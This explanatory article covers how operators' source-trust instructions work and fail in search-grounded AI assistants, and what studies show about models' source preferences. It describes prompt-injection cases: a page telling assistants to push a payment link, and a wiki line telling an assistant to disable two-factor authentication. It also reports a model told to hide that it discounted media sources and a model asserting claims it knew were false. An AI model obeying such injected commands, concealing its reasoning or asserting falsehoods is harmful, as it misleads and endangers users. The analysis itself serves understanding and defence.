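# Source-trust instructions in search-grounded AI assistants and how they fail

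## What is a source-trust instruction, and where does it act?

A search-grounded assistant is a language model that retrieves web pages, posts or documents and bases its answer on them. Search gives the model material newer than its training data and gives the reader sources to check. But web pages can contradict one another, and some are years old or exist to mislead. Operators (the companies and institutions that build products on a model) often respond by adding a source-trust instruction, which tells the model which sources to prefer, doubt or ignore. A simple example is "Prefer official sources."

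A source-trust instruction is one part of a provider's source-trust policy, which covers everything the provider uses to control reliance on sources. The policy also includes search ranking, filters that remove whole sites, and model training. These controls differ considerably in strength. An instruction works only if the model follows it, while a filter removes a page regardless of how the model would judge it.

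Suppose a city's new tram line was due to open on 14 June, but a signalling fault delayed the opening until 28 June. A local newspaper reports the correct date, while the transport authority's page, written in the spring, still gives 14 June. A user asks an assistant when the line opened, and the operator has told the assistant to prefer official sources.

### From the question to the citation

In the general method, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for the question and the model generates its answer from them. Before the search, the model reads the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. "Prefer official sources" is one of these instructions. Providers train their models to give the system prompt priority over most of what follows, but it is still text and can influence only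 what the model writes. This includes the search queries, the choice of pages to open, the answer and the citations, but nothing the search engine does.

The model then decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for giving its Claude models web access, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it concerns established facts. If the tram line opened years ago, the model may give a date from memory, and there are then no search results to which it can apply the preference for official sources. Operators can use the system prompt to encourage more searching.

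If the model does search, it writes a query. In Anthropic's worked example, the model's entire request to the search tool is "claude shannon birth date". An instruction can change the query; the model might add the transport authority's name, for instance. But since the request in that example contains only the query, a preference that the model leaves out of the query doesn't reach the search engine.

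Ranking comes next, and the instruction does not affect it. The search engine orders pages by its own criteria and returns a handful. If the authority's page is not among them, no wording in the system prompt can make the model cite it properly. At most, the model could write an address from memory, which would be made up even if the address happened to exist. A search can also match nothing, in which case Anthropic's tool returns an empty list. Operators who want control over this step need a domain filter. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets developers name up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains in its search tool, and the filter applies whatever the model does. This is a much firmer control than an instruction, but not obviously a better one for the tram question, because a filter that admits only the authority's site removes the newspaper, and with it any sign that the date is in doubt.

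An institution can go further and replace the open web with a curated corpus, a fixed collection of documents that somebody vets before the assistant may use them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Its corpus held about 670 expert-written articles. Software converted the question and the articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picked out the articles closest to the question, and passed them to one of Google's Gemini models. Editors had decided which sources to trust more than a decade before the question arrived, so the system prompt needed few instructions about sources. It told the model to base its answer on the articles and to admit when they did not suffice.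 The drawback was narrower coverage. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the corpus answers they scored addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the answers from open web search.

On the open web, the model has a list of results and must decide which to read. Each result in Anthropic's tool comes with an address, a title, the page's content and the date the site was last updated. Some of OpenAI's models can also open a page and search within it. An instruction can steer this step directly, since the model can go to the authority's page first. But the model has to work out which pages are official, mostly from names and addresses. The update date may not help much with the tram line, because a site that changed yesterday can still contain a sentence from the spring.

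The model now has two pages that disagree. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, a term that covers contradictions between two inputs and between an input and what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists conflicts within the model's own memory, which surface when different phrasings of a question draw different answers. The tram question could easily involve more than one kind. If the training data included articles announcing a 14 June opening, the model's memory would already match the authority's date before the search.

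The right way to settle a conflict depends on why the pages disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts disagreements among search results by cause, with separate categories for outdated information, misinformation and real differences of opinion. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same scheme, which also has a category for complementary information, where the question is underspecified and more than one answer can be right. The tram dates above are a case of outdated information. If the mayor had instead cut the ribbon on 14 June and passengers had boarded from 28 June, the dates would be complementary, and a good answer would give both. An assistant following "Prefer official sources" would answer 14 June in both cases.

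An instruction could improve accuracy most at this step, and models were not especially good at it when researchers last measured. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models sets of passages that contradicted one another. When the passages conflicted because information had changed over time, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, answered 68% of questions correctly, even though the researchers had put explicit dates on many of the passages. On misinformation, the best score was 61.5%. Current products run on newer models, which may well do better. Yang and colleagues also found that models rely more on the evidence that comes first. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on summaries about people or things that share a name. If larger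 models share even part of that tendency, the search engine's ordering affects which date the model accepts as well as which pages it receives.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which are links showing the reader where a statement came from. The citations are only a selection of its sources. According to OpenAI's documentation, the complete list of addresses the model consulted is often longer than the list of inline citations. An instruction can therefore change what the assistant cites without changing which claim it treats as true. An assistant told to prefer official sources might take 28 June from the newspaper but link to the authority's home page. It might also produce 14 June from memory and attach an official link that seems to fit. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides some direct evidence that citation can change separately from the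 answer. Amplifying certain internal components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct restored over 90% of missing citations while barely affecting whether the answers were correct.

### Trusting a source and obeying it

In this pipeline, "trust" can apply to a source or to a single claim. Trusting a source means expecting it to be reliable based on its record, as with the transport authority, which usually gets tram matters right. Trusting a claim means accepting one statement on one occasion, and here the authority's date is wrong. A general preference for a source is useful when the model knows nothing else about the claim. It is harmful when the model has specific evidence, such as a later report that explains the delay, but follows the source's reputation instead.

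Icelandic reviewers made eight complaints about Vísir, a mainstream news portal. Every complaint about trustworthiness concerned an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public, not the newsroom's own reporting. A list that approves or bans the whole site would therefore misjudge either the opinion pieces or the reporting. Anthropic's filters accept an address for a section of a site, such as a blog, which helps when a site keeps its sections separate. A page can also be poor evidence for one question and good evidence for another. One reviewer objected to a page when an answer used it for facts about the European Union, but found the same page "very appropriate" when the question was about what people were arguing.

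An assistant should not obey commands it finds on a page, even if the page is a credible source. The authority's page is credible on trams, but if it ended with a line telling AI assistants to recommend the annual pass and link to a payment site, the assistant should not comply. The two large developers whose rules are public agree. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), its statement of how Claude should behave, classes search results as "conversational inputs". Claude should judge how reliable they are, with scepticism towards low-quality websites, and should treat any instructions inside them as information rather than as commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks authority by where a message comes from, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer, then the user. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default. In one of its examples, a page asks visiting language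 models to put a particular link in their reply, and the correct reply leaves the link out. The ranking was still in place in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described this "Chain of Command" as the core of the spec.

Credibility is a reason to believe a statement, but a command is neither true nor false. A command would bind the assistant because of the role of whoever gives it, and the transport authority has no role in the conversation, even if it is an expert on trams. Also, if credible pages could give orders, anyone who slipped a sentence onto one, through a comment box or a stolen password, would control every assistant that read it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and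 ask the user before going ahead.

That user had, however, delegated authority, which operators and users may legitimately do. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction can give a document some of its authority, as when a programmer expects a coding assistant to follow the project's guidelines file. "Prefer official sources" does not delegate authority. It covers whose statements the assistant should weigh more heavily, but not whose orders it should follow. An operator who writes "trust this site completely" should probably specify which of the two they mean.

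### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the model does not follow the instruction. The web-search prompt in the Icelandic study listed nearly a hundred preferred domains, to be favoured over blogs, opinion columns and social media. Einarsson and colleagues ran their 287 questions with and without the list, using Gemini 3 Pro in April 2026. The share of citations going to the listed domains rose from 12% without the list to 21% with it. This does not necessarily mean the model failed to follow the instruction, because the prompt allowed other reputable sources where the list fell short, and the search engine may not have returned many listed pages. The researchers also note that a citation outside the list is not necessarily bad. Still, about four in five citations went to unlisted domains even with the list in the prompt, so an operator could not have relied on it to determine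 which sources the answers used.

An assistant can also over-apply an instruction, following it where it does harm. For example, it might report 14 June because the authority is official and the newspaper is not. Rules that are sound on average do harm in exceptional cases, and making them stricter makes this worse. One Icelandic reviewer hesitated over a personal blog that cited no references but came from an expert with long experience, and called it a matter of judgement. A firm ban on blogs would have excluded the page without anyone looking at it.

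Once outsiders know or guess what an assistant trusts, they can exploit it. Someone who wants to spread a false tram date or, more plausibly, sell fake tickets can register a web address that resembles the authority's and imitate its style. The assistant then follows its instruction but reaches the wrong page. Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need to imitate a trusted source. Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put a fabricated claim on a personal page in 2026 and saw mainstream assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

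Instructions and trusted collections also go out of date when nobody updates them. A site can change owners or move to a new address while the list stays the same. The Evrópuvefur corpus dated from 2011 to 2013, when Iceland was last negotiating to join the European Union, and nobody had updated it since. Reviewers marked 18 of its articles as outdated, even though this was the material the service had most reason to trust. The review form offered no other complaint for those articles, so the count doesn't measure their other faults. Pages on the open web also went out of date, but over a shorter period. One reviewer rejected a page partly because the authorities had since confirmed the referendum for 29 August.

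## What do published instructions tell assistants about sources?

The tram line and its instruction to "prefer official sources" were invented. Real instructions are hard to find because the large developers publish only some of the instructions they give their models, and much of what they leave out concerns search.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core system prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The software developer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). According to its reply, further blocks follow the core prompt, including one with "web search and citation guidelines". A model's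 account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement.

Other companies seem to publish less. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. xAI, the maker of Grok, has a public repository of Grok's prompts, but its last update was still from 18 November 2025 when xAI's GitHub page showed September 2026 updates to other projects. The repository was incomplete before that, too. In July 2025 Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line xAI had blamed for antisemitic posts by Grok appeared nowhere in the published history. The Grok wordings below all date from 2025, and xAI may well have replaced them.

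OpenAI instead publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave in general. The University of California, San Francisco's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* names the Spec as OpenAI's main document on system instructions. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't address. But the Spec is a statement of aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

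### Six forms of instruction

The most concrete instructions name specific domains. When people ask about illegal drugs, Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5.1 redirect them to harm-reduction sites "such as dancesafe.org, tripsit.me, and psychonautwiki.org". Willison ran a script over every other Claude prompt on record and found no web address outside Anthropic's own sites. Ordinary software could apply a fixed list by matching domains, but "such as" leaves Claude to decide which unlisted sites are similar enough to recommend. This list also covers only where Claude sends people, whereas the Icelandic list concerned the evidence for the answer itself. OpenAI has built one source preference into the search step. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, developers can now use healthcare configurations that search a dedicated medical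 index.

A rule about a category of sources covers even sources that nobody has listed. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported. To apply this, Grok had to classify whether a page belonged to the media and whether a sentence on it expressed a viewpoint. Both can be hard to judge in borderline cases. "The line opened on 28 June" is plainly a report, but "the line finally opened after a botched launch" also contains a viewpoint, and a journalist's private newsletter may or may not count as media. xAI also didn't specify which direction of bias Grok should assume or how heavily it should discount the statement. The next line, which Willison quotes, was "No need to repeat this to the user", so a reader would probably not have learned that Grok was discounting anything.

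A criterion describes what makes a source good and leaves the model to find sources that meet it. A common criterion ranks primary sources, which come from people or institutions directly involved, above secondary sources, which report what others did or wrote. On 11 July 2025, xAI told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder. That wording applies the criterion to a whole category, the mainstream media, though some of its reports are primary sources. For example, a mainstream newspaper reporter who watched the first tram leave is a primary source for its departure. Since a page can be primary for one claim and secondary for another, the model has to judge it again for each question.

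Anthropic's published criteria mostly concern whether information is current. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian documentation page that gives the prompt of 9 June 2026 in English, does not rank publishers or websites. Anthropic does ask Claude to share "the most accurate, up to date information available" when it recommends support services. It names an eating-disorder helpline that has permanently closed and gives a replacement, presumably because earlier training data still pointed to the old one. The prompt also gives the end of January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude's knowledge. When newer events might have made that knowledge outdated, Claude should say so and direct the person to web search. Claude therefore has to estimate which facts could have changed, even when nothing in its memory suggests a change.

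Balance rules apply to the whole set of sources. In July 2025, xAI told Grok 4 to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions, as quoted by Willison. To follow this rule, a model has to decide who the parties are. For a late tram, they might be the transport authority, the signalling company and the passengers, but opposition councillors would probably want to be included, and so would a campaigner who blames sabotage. The rule doesn't settle whether to include the campaigner. With this rule in its prompt, Grok 4 sometimes looked up posts by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering questions about Israel and Palestine. Willison doubted that anything in the prompt told it to.

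Anthropic asks for balance in Claude's answer rather than in its search. When Claude writes a persuasive case for a position, Anthropic wants it to end with "opposing perspectives or empirical disputes". Claude still has to judge which opposing positions are serious, but it could follow the rule from memory, without searching for them.

Some instructions apply only to one topic. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026), directs people who ask about this to Anthropic's statement. Such an instruction works only if the model recognises the topic, even when a question raises it indirectly. This one also makes Anthropic's statement the reference on a dispute in which Anthropic has an interest. Anthropic partly offsets that by asking Claude to give a fair account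 and to check for newer information when it can search. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources on questions about Grok's identity. An earlier Grok 3 instruction, reported by VentureBeat, excluded sources based on what they claimed about Musk and Donald Trump, regardless of who published them.

The remaining form concerns how to treat retrieved text. OpenAI's rule is that models should not obey retrieved commands but count them "as information rather than instructions". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz traces this rule to the 2024 Spec. To follow it, a model has to track where each passage came from, perhaps across dozens of pages, and tell commands from statements. The October 2025 version is more flexible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this matches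 what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. The model must therefore guess the user's intentions before it can decide whether a sentence on a page counts as an order. OpenAI seems aware of the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, where the older list had a general entry for harmful instructions.

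### Three rules applied to five search results

Suppose a user asks when the tram line opened and why it was late, and the search returns five pages. The authority's page from the spring gives 14 June as the opening date. The newspaper's report gives 28 June and mentions the signalling fault. A column on the newspaper's site also gives 28 June and blames the mayor. An engineer's blog has a scan of the official inspection report, which describes the fault but predates the opening. The signalling company's press release, also from before the opening, says its equipment worked properly.

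The table applies one list, one category rule and one criterion to these pages.

| Search result | List: prefer the authority's and the newspaper's sites | Category: avoid blogs and opinion columns | Criterion: prefer primary sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's spring page | Listed | No objection | Primary |
| Newspaper report | Listed | No objection | Secondary |
| Newspaper column | Listed | Avoid | Secondary |
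| Inspection report on a blog | Not listed | Avoid | Primary |
| Company press release | Not listed | No objection | Primary |

Each page gets a different set of verdicts. The list gives the column the same verdict as the news report because they share a domain. The category rule rejects the column, but it also rejects the inspection report, the best evidence on the cause of the delay, because of where the engineer posted it. The criterion accepts the inspection report, although the model may be unable to check that the scan is genuine. It also favours the press release, whose author has an obvious motive to blame somebody else.

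Only the authority's spring page does well under all three rules, and it gives the wrong date. An operator who combined the rules to be safer would therefore make this error more likely. The model can avoid it by applying the criterion to the claim rather than the whole page. The spring page is first-hand evidence of what the authority planned, but it can't be first-hand evidence of what happened in late June. On that reading, the newspaper is the better source for the date and the inspection report for the cause. This takes judgement about dates, authorship and motive, which the operator may have hoped to avoid by writing a rule.

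### Whose instruction wins?

An operator's rules may conflict with the provider's rules or with a user's request, such as a request for the newspaper's version. OpenAI settles such conflicts with its Chain of Command. According to OpenAI, its levels since September 2025 have been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root and system rules come from OpenAI, while an operator's system prompt ranks at the developer level, despite its name. Guidelines are OpenAI's weakest defaults. Mowshowitz found the order "fundamentally unchanged" in the October 2026 version.

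If the operator has written "Cite only the transport authority" and the user asks for a link to the newspaper, the operator's instruction takes precedence. If the operator has written nothing about sources, the user can choose them, within OpenAI's own rules. A user can override a guideline without mentioning it, so a request for local gossip about the tram would presumably override any guideline-level preference for reputable outlets.

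It is harder to decide what to do when an operator has written "Prefer official sources" and a user wants the newspaper. Rank settles this only if the two instructions conflict, and "prefer" leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and to consider other evidence about what its author wants. An operator who only wanted to keep rumours out would probably accept the newspaper, but one with a legal duty to quote the official timetable might object strongly. Operators could remove this guesswork by stating whether users may change the preference.

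OpenAI's new guidance covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. If a user asked for official sources last month, that is some evidence of what they want today, but on Mowshowitz's reading, remembered context should not override the details of the present request.

Anthropic's June 2026 prompt tells Claude to treat tagged content in the user's message with caution, because users can put text inside tags that appear to come from Anthropic. For example, if a user writes inside such a tag that Anthropic has verified a certain ticket site, Claude should not trust the site on that basis alone.

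Rank decides which instruction applies, but it doesn't determine which date is true. If an operator restricts citations to the authority's site, the assistant can comply honestly by reporting that the authority's page gives 14 June. Telling the user that the line opened on 14 June, after reading the newspaper's report of the delay, would conflict with honesty, one of the five values in OpenAI's current Spec. Models aren't always honest in such cases. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a model from 2026, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. At least in some circumstances, it more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false.

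## Which sources do models favour when nobody instructs them?

Models favour some sources over others before anyone instructs them. A model has a source preference if, between equally good pieces of information, it favours one because of the name attached to it. An operator's instruction, such as "Prefer official sources", either reinforces these preferences or works against them.

Source preferences are hard to measure because a government page and a forum post usually differ in wording, detail and accuracy as well as publisher. A model that picks the government page may have picked it because the text was better.

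### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided the problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and wrote alternative values for single attributes, so that a building might hold 250 people in one version and 280 in another. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Both facts in a pair were about equally plausible, and no model could have learned the right answer in training. The sources were government agencies, local newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

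The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so they are older and mostly much smaller than the models in current products. Each model saw the two versions as small tables, followed by a question and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, first without source labels and then with a source named above each table. Their measure is the difference:

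preference = P(A, with source labels) − P(A, without source labels)

In a made-up example about the tram line, table A gives the date as 28 June and table B gives it as 14 June. Without labels, the model assigns A a probability of 55%. When the newspaper is named above A and the transport authority above B, the probability of A falls to 40%. The preference is 40 − 55 = −15 points, so the labels moved the model 15 points towards the authority. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any effect of the dates themselves. Many models also favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

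All 13 models preferred a fact with any kind of source to a fact with none. Across the models, government came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

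Models that had to choose between A and B might have shown a preference only because they couldn't decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which seems the best reply when two unlabelled tables disagree. Most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources in the same order.

A model with these habits would probably favour the transport authority's outdated page even without instructions. "Prefer official sources" adds to that preference, and an operator who wanted the newspaper's date would have to overcome it. To tell whether the instruction caused the assistant to cite official pages, an operator has to compare the results with a run that leaves it out, which is why the Icelandic researchers ran their questions both with and without their list.

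### One claim, shown twice

The models' ranking of sources was fragile. Schuster and colleagues paired a claim from a government source with a conflicting claim from social media, the least trusted source, and varied how often the social media claim appeared.

When the same account's table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim. The average shift was 30.0 points, even though the repetition added no independent evidence. When two different accounts each had their own copy of the table, the shift was 33.9 points. When a single copy appeared under both accounts' names, the models stayed with the government's claim, and the shift was only 6.2 points.

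Repetition bias is a model's tendency to believe a claim more because it appears several times in its input. The models responded much more to the number of copies than to the number of independent sources, roughly the reverse of what a careful reader would do. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, favoured government sources over social media by 3.4 points when each claim appeared once, but repetition shifted its preference by 33 points. People similarly rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

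Repetition is common on the web, where sites reprint agency reports and press releases. If a dozen sites had copied the transport authority's spring announcement, 14 June might appear a dozen times in the search results and 28 June once. The experiment used exact copies, but copies on the web are often reworded or shortened. Reworded copies may influence models less, but they are harder for software to find and remove. Telling the models to ignore repetition only partly reduced their bias towards repeated claims, but training removed most of it from Gemma 3 4B.

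### The outlet's name or the article?

Tests with invented sources show how models treat a type of source, but users encounter real sources, whose reputations the model has absorbed in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. Most were small models from 2024 and 2025, with GPT-4.1 Mini probably the best known. In the news test, a model saw two versions of the same story under different outlet names and had to say which showed higher journalistic standards. The researchers tested every pair of outlets and counted how often each outlet won.

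The larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how to rank sources. The rankings depended on the subject. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health, but only 19% for papers about computer vision.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, the model had to choose one of three articles and explain its choice. The researchers hid the outlet names in one condition, showed them in another and swapped them in a third, for example by putting left-leaning outlets' names on right-leaning articles and the reverse.

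The last condition is a source-swap test, which exchanges the articles' source labels without changing their content and records whether the model's choice changes. It should not change if only the content matters. Most models' choices shifted noticeably towards articles labelled with left-leaning or centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles did well when they carried those labels. The smallest models chose fairly evenly across outlets, consistent with their weaker preferences in the first test.

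Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used the same website to study citations, which are closer to what a search-grounded assistant produces. They wrote 1,340 questions about events in 2024 and gave five models one left-leaning and one right-leaning article for each. The models wrote an answer with citations, and the researchers computed an index:

index = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (all citations) × 100

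All five models favoured left-leaning articles, with scores from 4.97 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.64 for Qwen2.5-14B. Even the highest score is a small tilt, with about 55 of every 100 citations going to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one, but a small tilt adds up over many answers. Six ordinary retrieval programs showed less of a tilt when ranking the same pairs of articles, scoring between −2.84 and 1.64.

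Dai and colleagues also removed and swapped the outlet names to separate their effect from that of the articles' content. If the content contributed 2 points to the index and the names 7, the index would be 9 with the correct names, 2 with no names and −5 with the names swapped. The real results followed this pattern closely. Removing the names eliminated most of the tilt, and swapping them moved the index about as far again, so that the models favoured right-leaning articles with left-leaning names. The name was also a much clearer signal of an outlet's leaning than the text. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified the leaning 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name but only 63.6% of the time from the article's text.

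*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar tilt in ChatGPT and Claude, which cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN much more often than Fox News and the *New York Post*. The pattern was less clear for Gemini, but 99.4% of its citations fell outside the ten outlets the researchers had selected, so the test provides little evidence of whether Gemini shares the tilt.

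Asking a model which sources it prefers is an unreliable way to find out. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated and actual preferences were both significant but went in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues found that agreement between stated and actual rankings varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories.

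### Do the preferences survive in working agents?

The multiple-choice tests by Schuster and colleagues have several limits. The models could not reason step by step or write their own answers, and they received the facts in tables rather than web pages. Both sides of every conflict were equally plausible, whereas on the web one side is often absurd. The tests were also in English, and people in other countries may not rank governments and newspapers as these models did. A newer model that searches for itself and reasons before choosing might rely much less on source names.

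*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested which sources 12 agents favour without instructions, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Each agent wrote its own search query, received up to ten live web results, reasoned about them and selected those worth showing the user.

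Since the results came from the real web, the researchers couldn't make the content identical, so they paired results that met the same user requirements. A separate language model judged which requirements each result met, using titles and text extracts but no web addresses or site names. If a user wanted a hotel in Madrid with breakfast and a pool, two results formed a pair only if they met exactly the same subset of those requirements. Human checkers agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

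The order of the results could also influence the agent, so the researchers rotated each list and ran it again until every item had appeared once in every position. They then compared paired items at the same position.

They turned the outcomes into a rating for each site, a little like a chess rating, so that a site didn't look good merely because it had met weak rivals. With the average site at 0, a site with rating β gets the score

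(e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

where ν reflects how often the agent selects both items or neither. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, the score is about 0.12. The agent should then select that site's items 12 percentage points more often than an average site's items that meet the same requirements.

Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others, and the agents mostly agreed. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Reddit and YouTube scored below average with every agent in all three areas, with Reddit between −13 and −51 points. Social media accounts also ranked low in the tests with invented sources, although another reason for Reddit's low scores may be that a discussion thread is a poor answer to someone who wants to book a room.

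Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met exactly one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected one of the two. The agent picked the worse item 19% of the time when neither site was clearly favoured or disfavoured, 68% when the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and 2% in the reverse case. These figures are medians across agents and areas.

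This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of a site's name, because the researchers classified the sites using the same runs, and a favoured site's pages may have other strengths, such as clearer descriptions. When they hid all addresses and site names, the scores of favoured sites fell by 5.8 points on average and those of disfavoured sites rose by 5.9. Among the most common sites with a significant preference, typical scores were about +15 for favoured sites and −18 for disfavoured ones. These figures cover different groups of sites, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the preference came from features of the items other than names and addresses.

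A source-swap test gives cleaner evidence. The agent had to choose between two matched items, one with a favoured site's address and the other with a disfavoured site's. The researchers then swapped the addresses. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, agents chose an item when it carried the favoured address.

| Agent | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
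| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 4.1 (not significant) | 11.8 |

A 27-point difference means that GPT-5.6 Luna chose an item about 63% of the time under a favoured shop's address and about 37% under a disfavoured one. These agents reasoned before choosing, so reasoning alone does not remove the effect. The preferences also don't seem to fade as models improve. Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in the newer Qwen and Llama models, and both Khan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models.

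The study's agents could read only titles, extracts and addresses, while an assistant that opens the full page has more information. The agents were also choosing things such as rugs and hotels, which is a different task from deciding which of two dates is true. Few studies have measured how strongly today's best models favour an official page over a newspaper that contradicts it.

### How training can create a preference

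Song and colleagues also showed one way a preference can arise. They invented pairs of shops with names like Kelto and Varnis, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. They then trained three small models, of 8 to 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of real products to choose the product in each pair that met one more of the user's requirements. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on a better and a worse reply to make the better one more likely.

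The reward never depended on the shop, but in one version of the training, the shop name Kelto was on the better product in 80% of the pairs. The researchers then had the models choose between products that met the same requirements. On average across three such pairs of shops, the models chose the shop in Kelto's role 70% to 75% of the time. They chose it 25% to 29% of the time when it had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, and close to 50% of the time when the split was even. The models had learned to use the name as a shortcut for quality and kept using it when it no longer indicated quality.

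The same training can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

This shows that ordinary training can create a source preference by accident, but it doesn't establish that commercial models acquired theirs this way. Some evidence supports that explanation. Among the sites that appeared most often in searches, those whose items met more of the users' requirements tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78 in the three areas. One would expect this pattern if the models had picked up on real differences in quality.

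Khan and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. This didn't fit the rankings, because Fox News appeared near the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high. They also found markedly different preferences in two models built on the same version of Llama but trained differently afterwards. The later training therefore seems to matter, though the researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

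### A fault or useful knowledge?

A preference for certain sources is not obviously a defect. If two accounts conflict and nothing else separates them, it is sensible to trust the source with the better record. Models that favour a medical journal for medicine but not for computer vision are using knowledge about where expertise lies. Reputation is arguably relevant even to the question in Khan and colleagues' news test, because an outlet's name is some evidence of its journalistic standards. Dai and colleagues advise against removing outlet names to correct the political tilt, since the names also help a model tell established journalism from unverified sites.

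The preference becomes a fault when it outweighs better evidence about the item itself. One agent in the study by Song and colleagues chose a Walmart T-shirt partly because Walmart was likely to meet the user's price limit. Neither listing gave a price, so this was a reasonable guess. But when the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, the five models they tested still mostly chose the favoured shop. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of choosing it fell only from 96% to 94%, while the rate for the much smaller Tulu 3 8B fell from 88% to 59%. A shop's name might suggest more than price, so some remaining preference could be justified, but a rate of 94% is hard to defend on those grounds when both products meet the same requirements.

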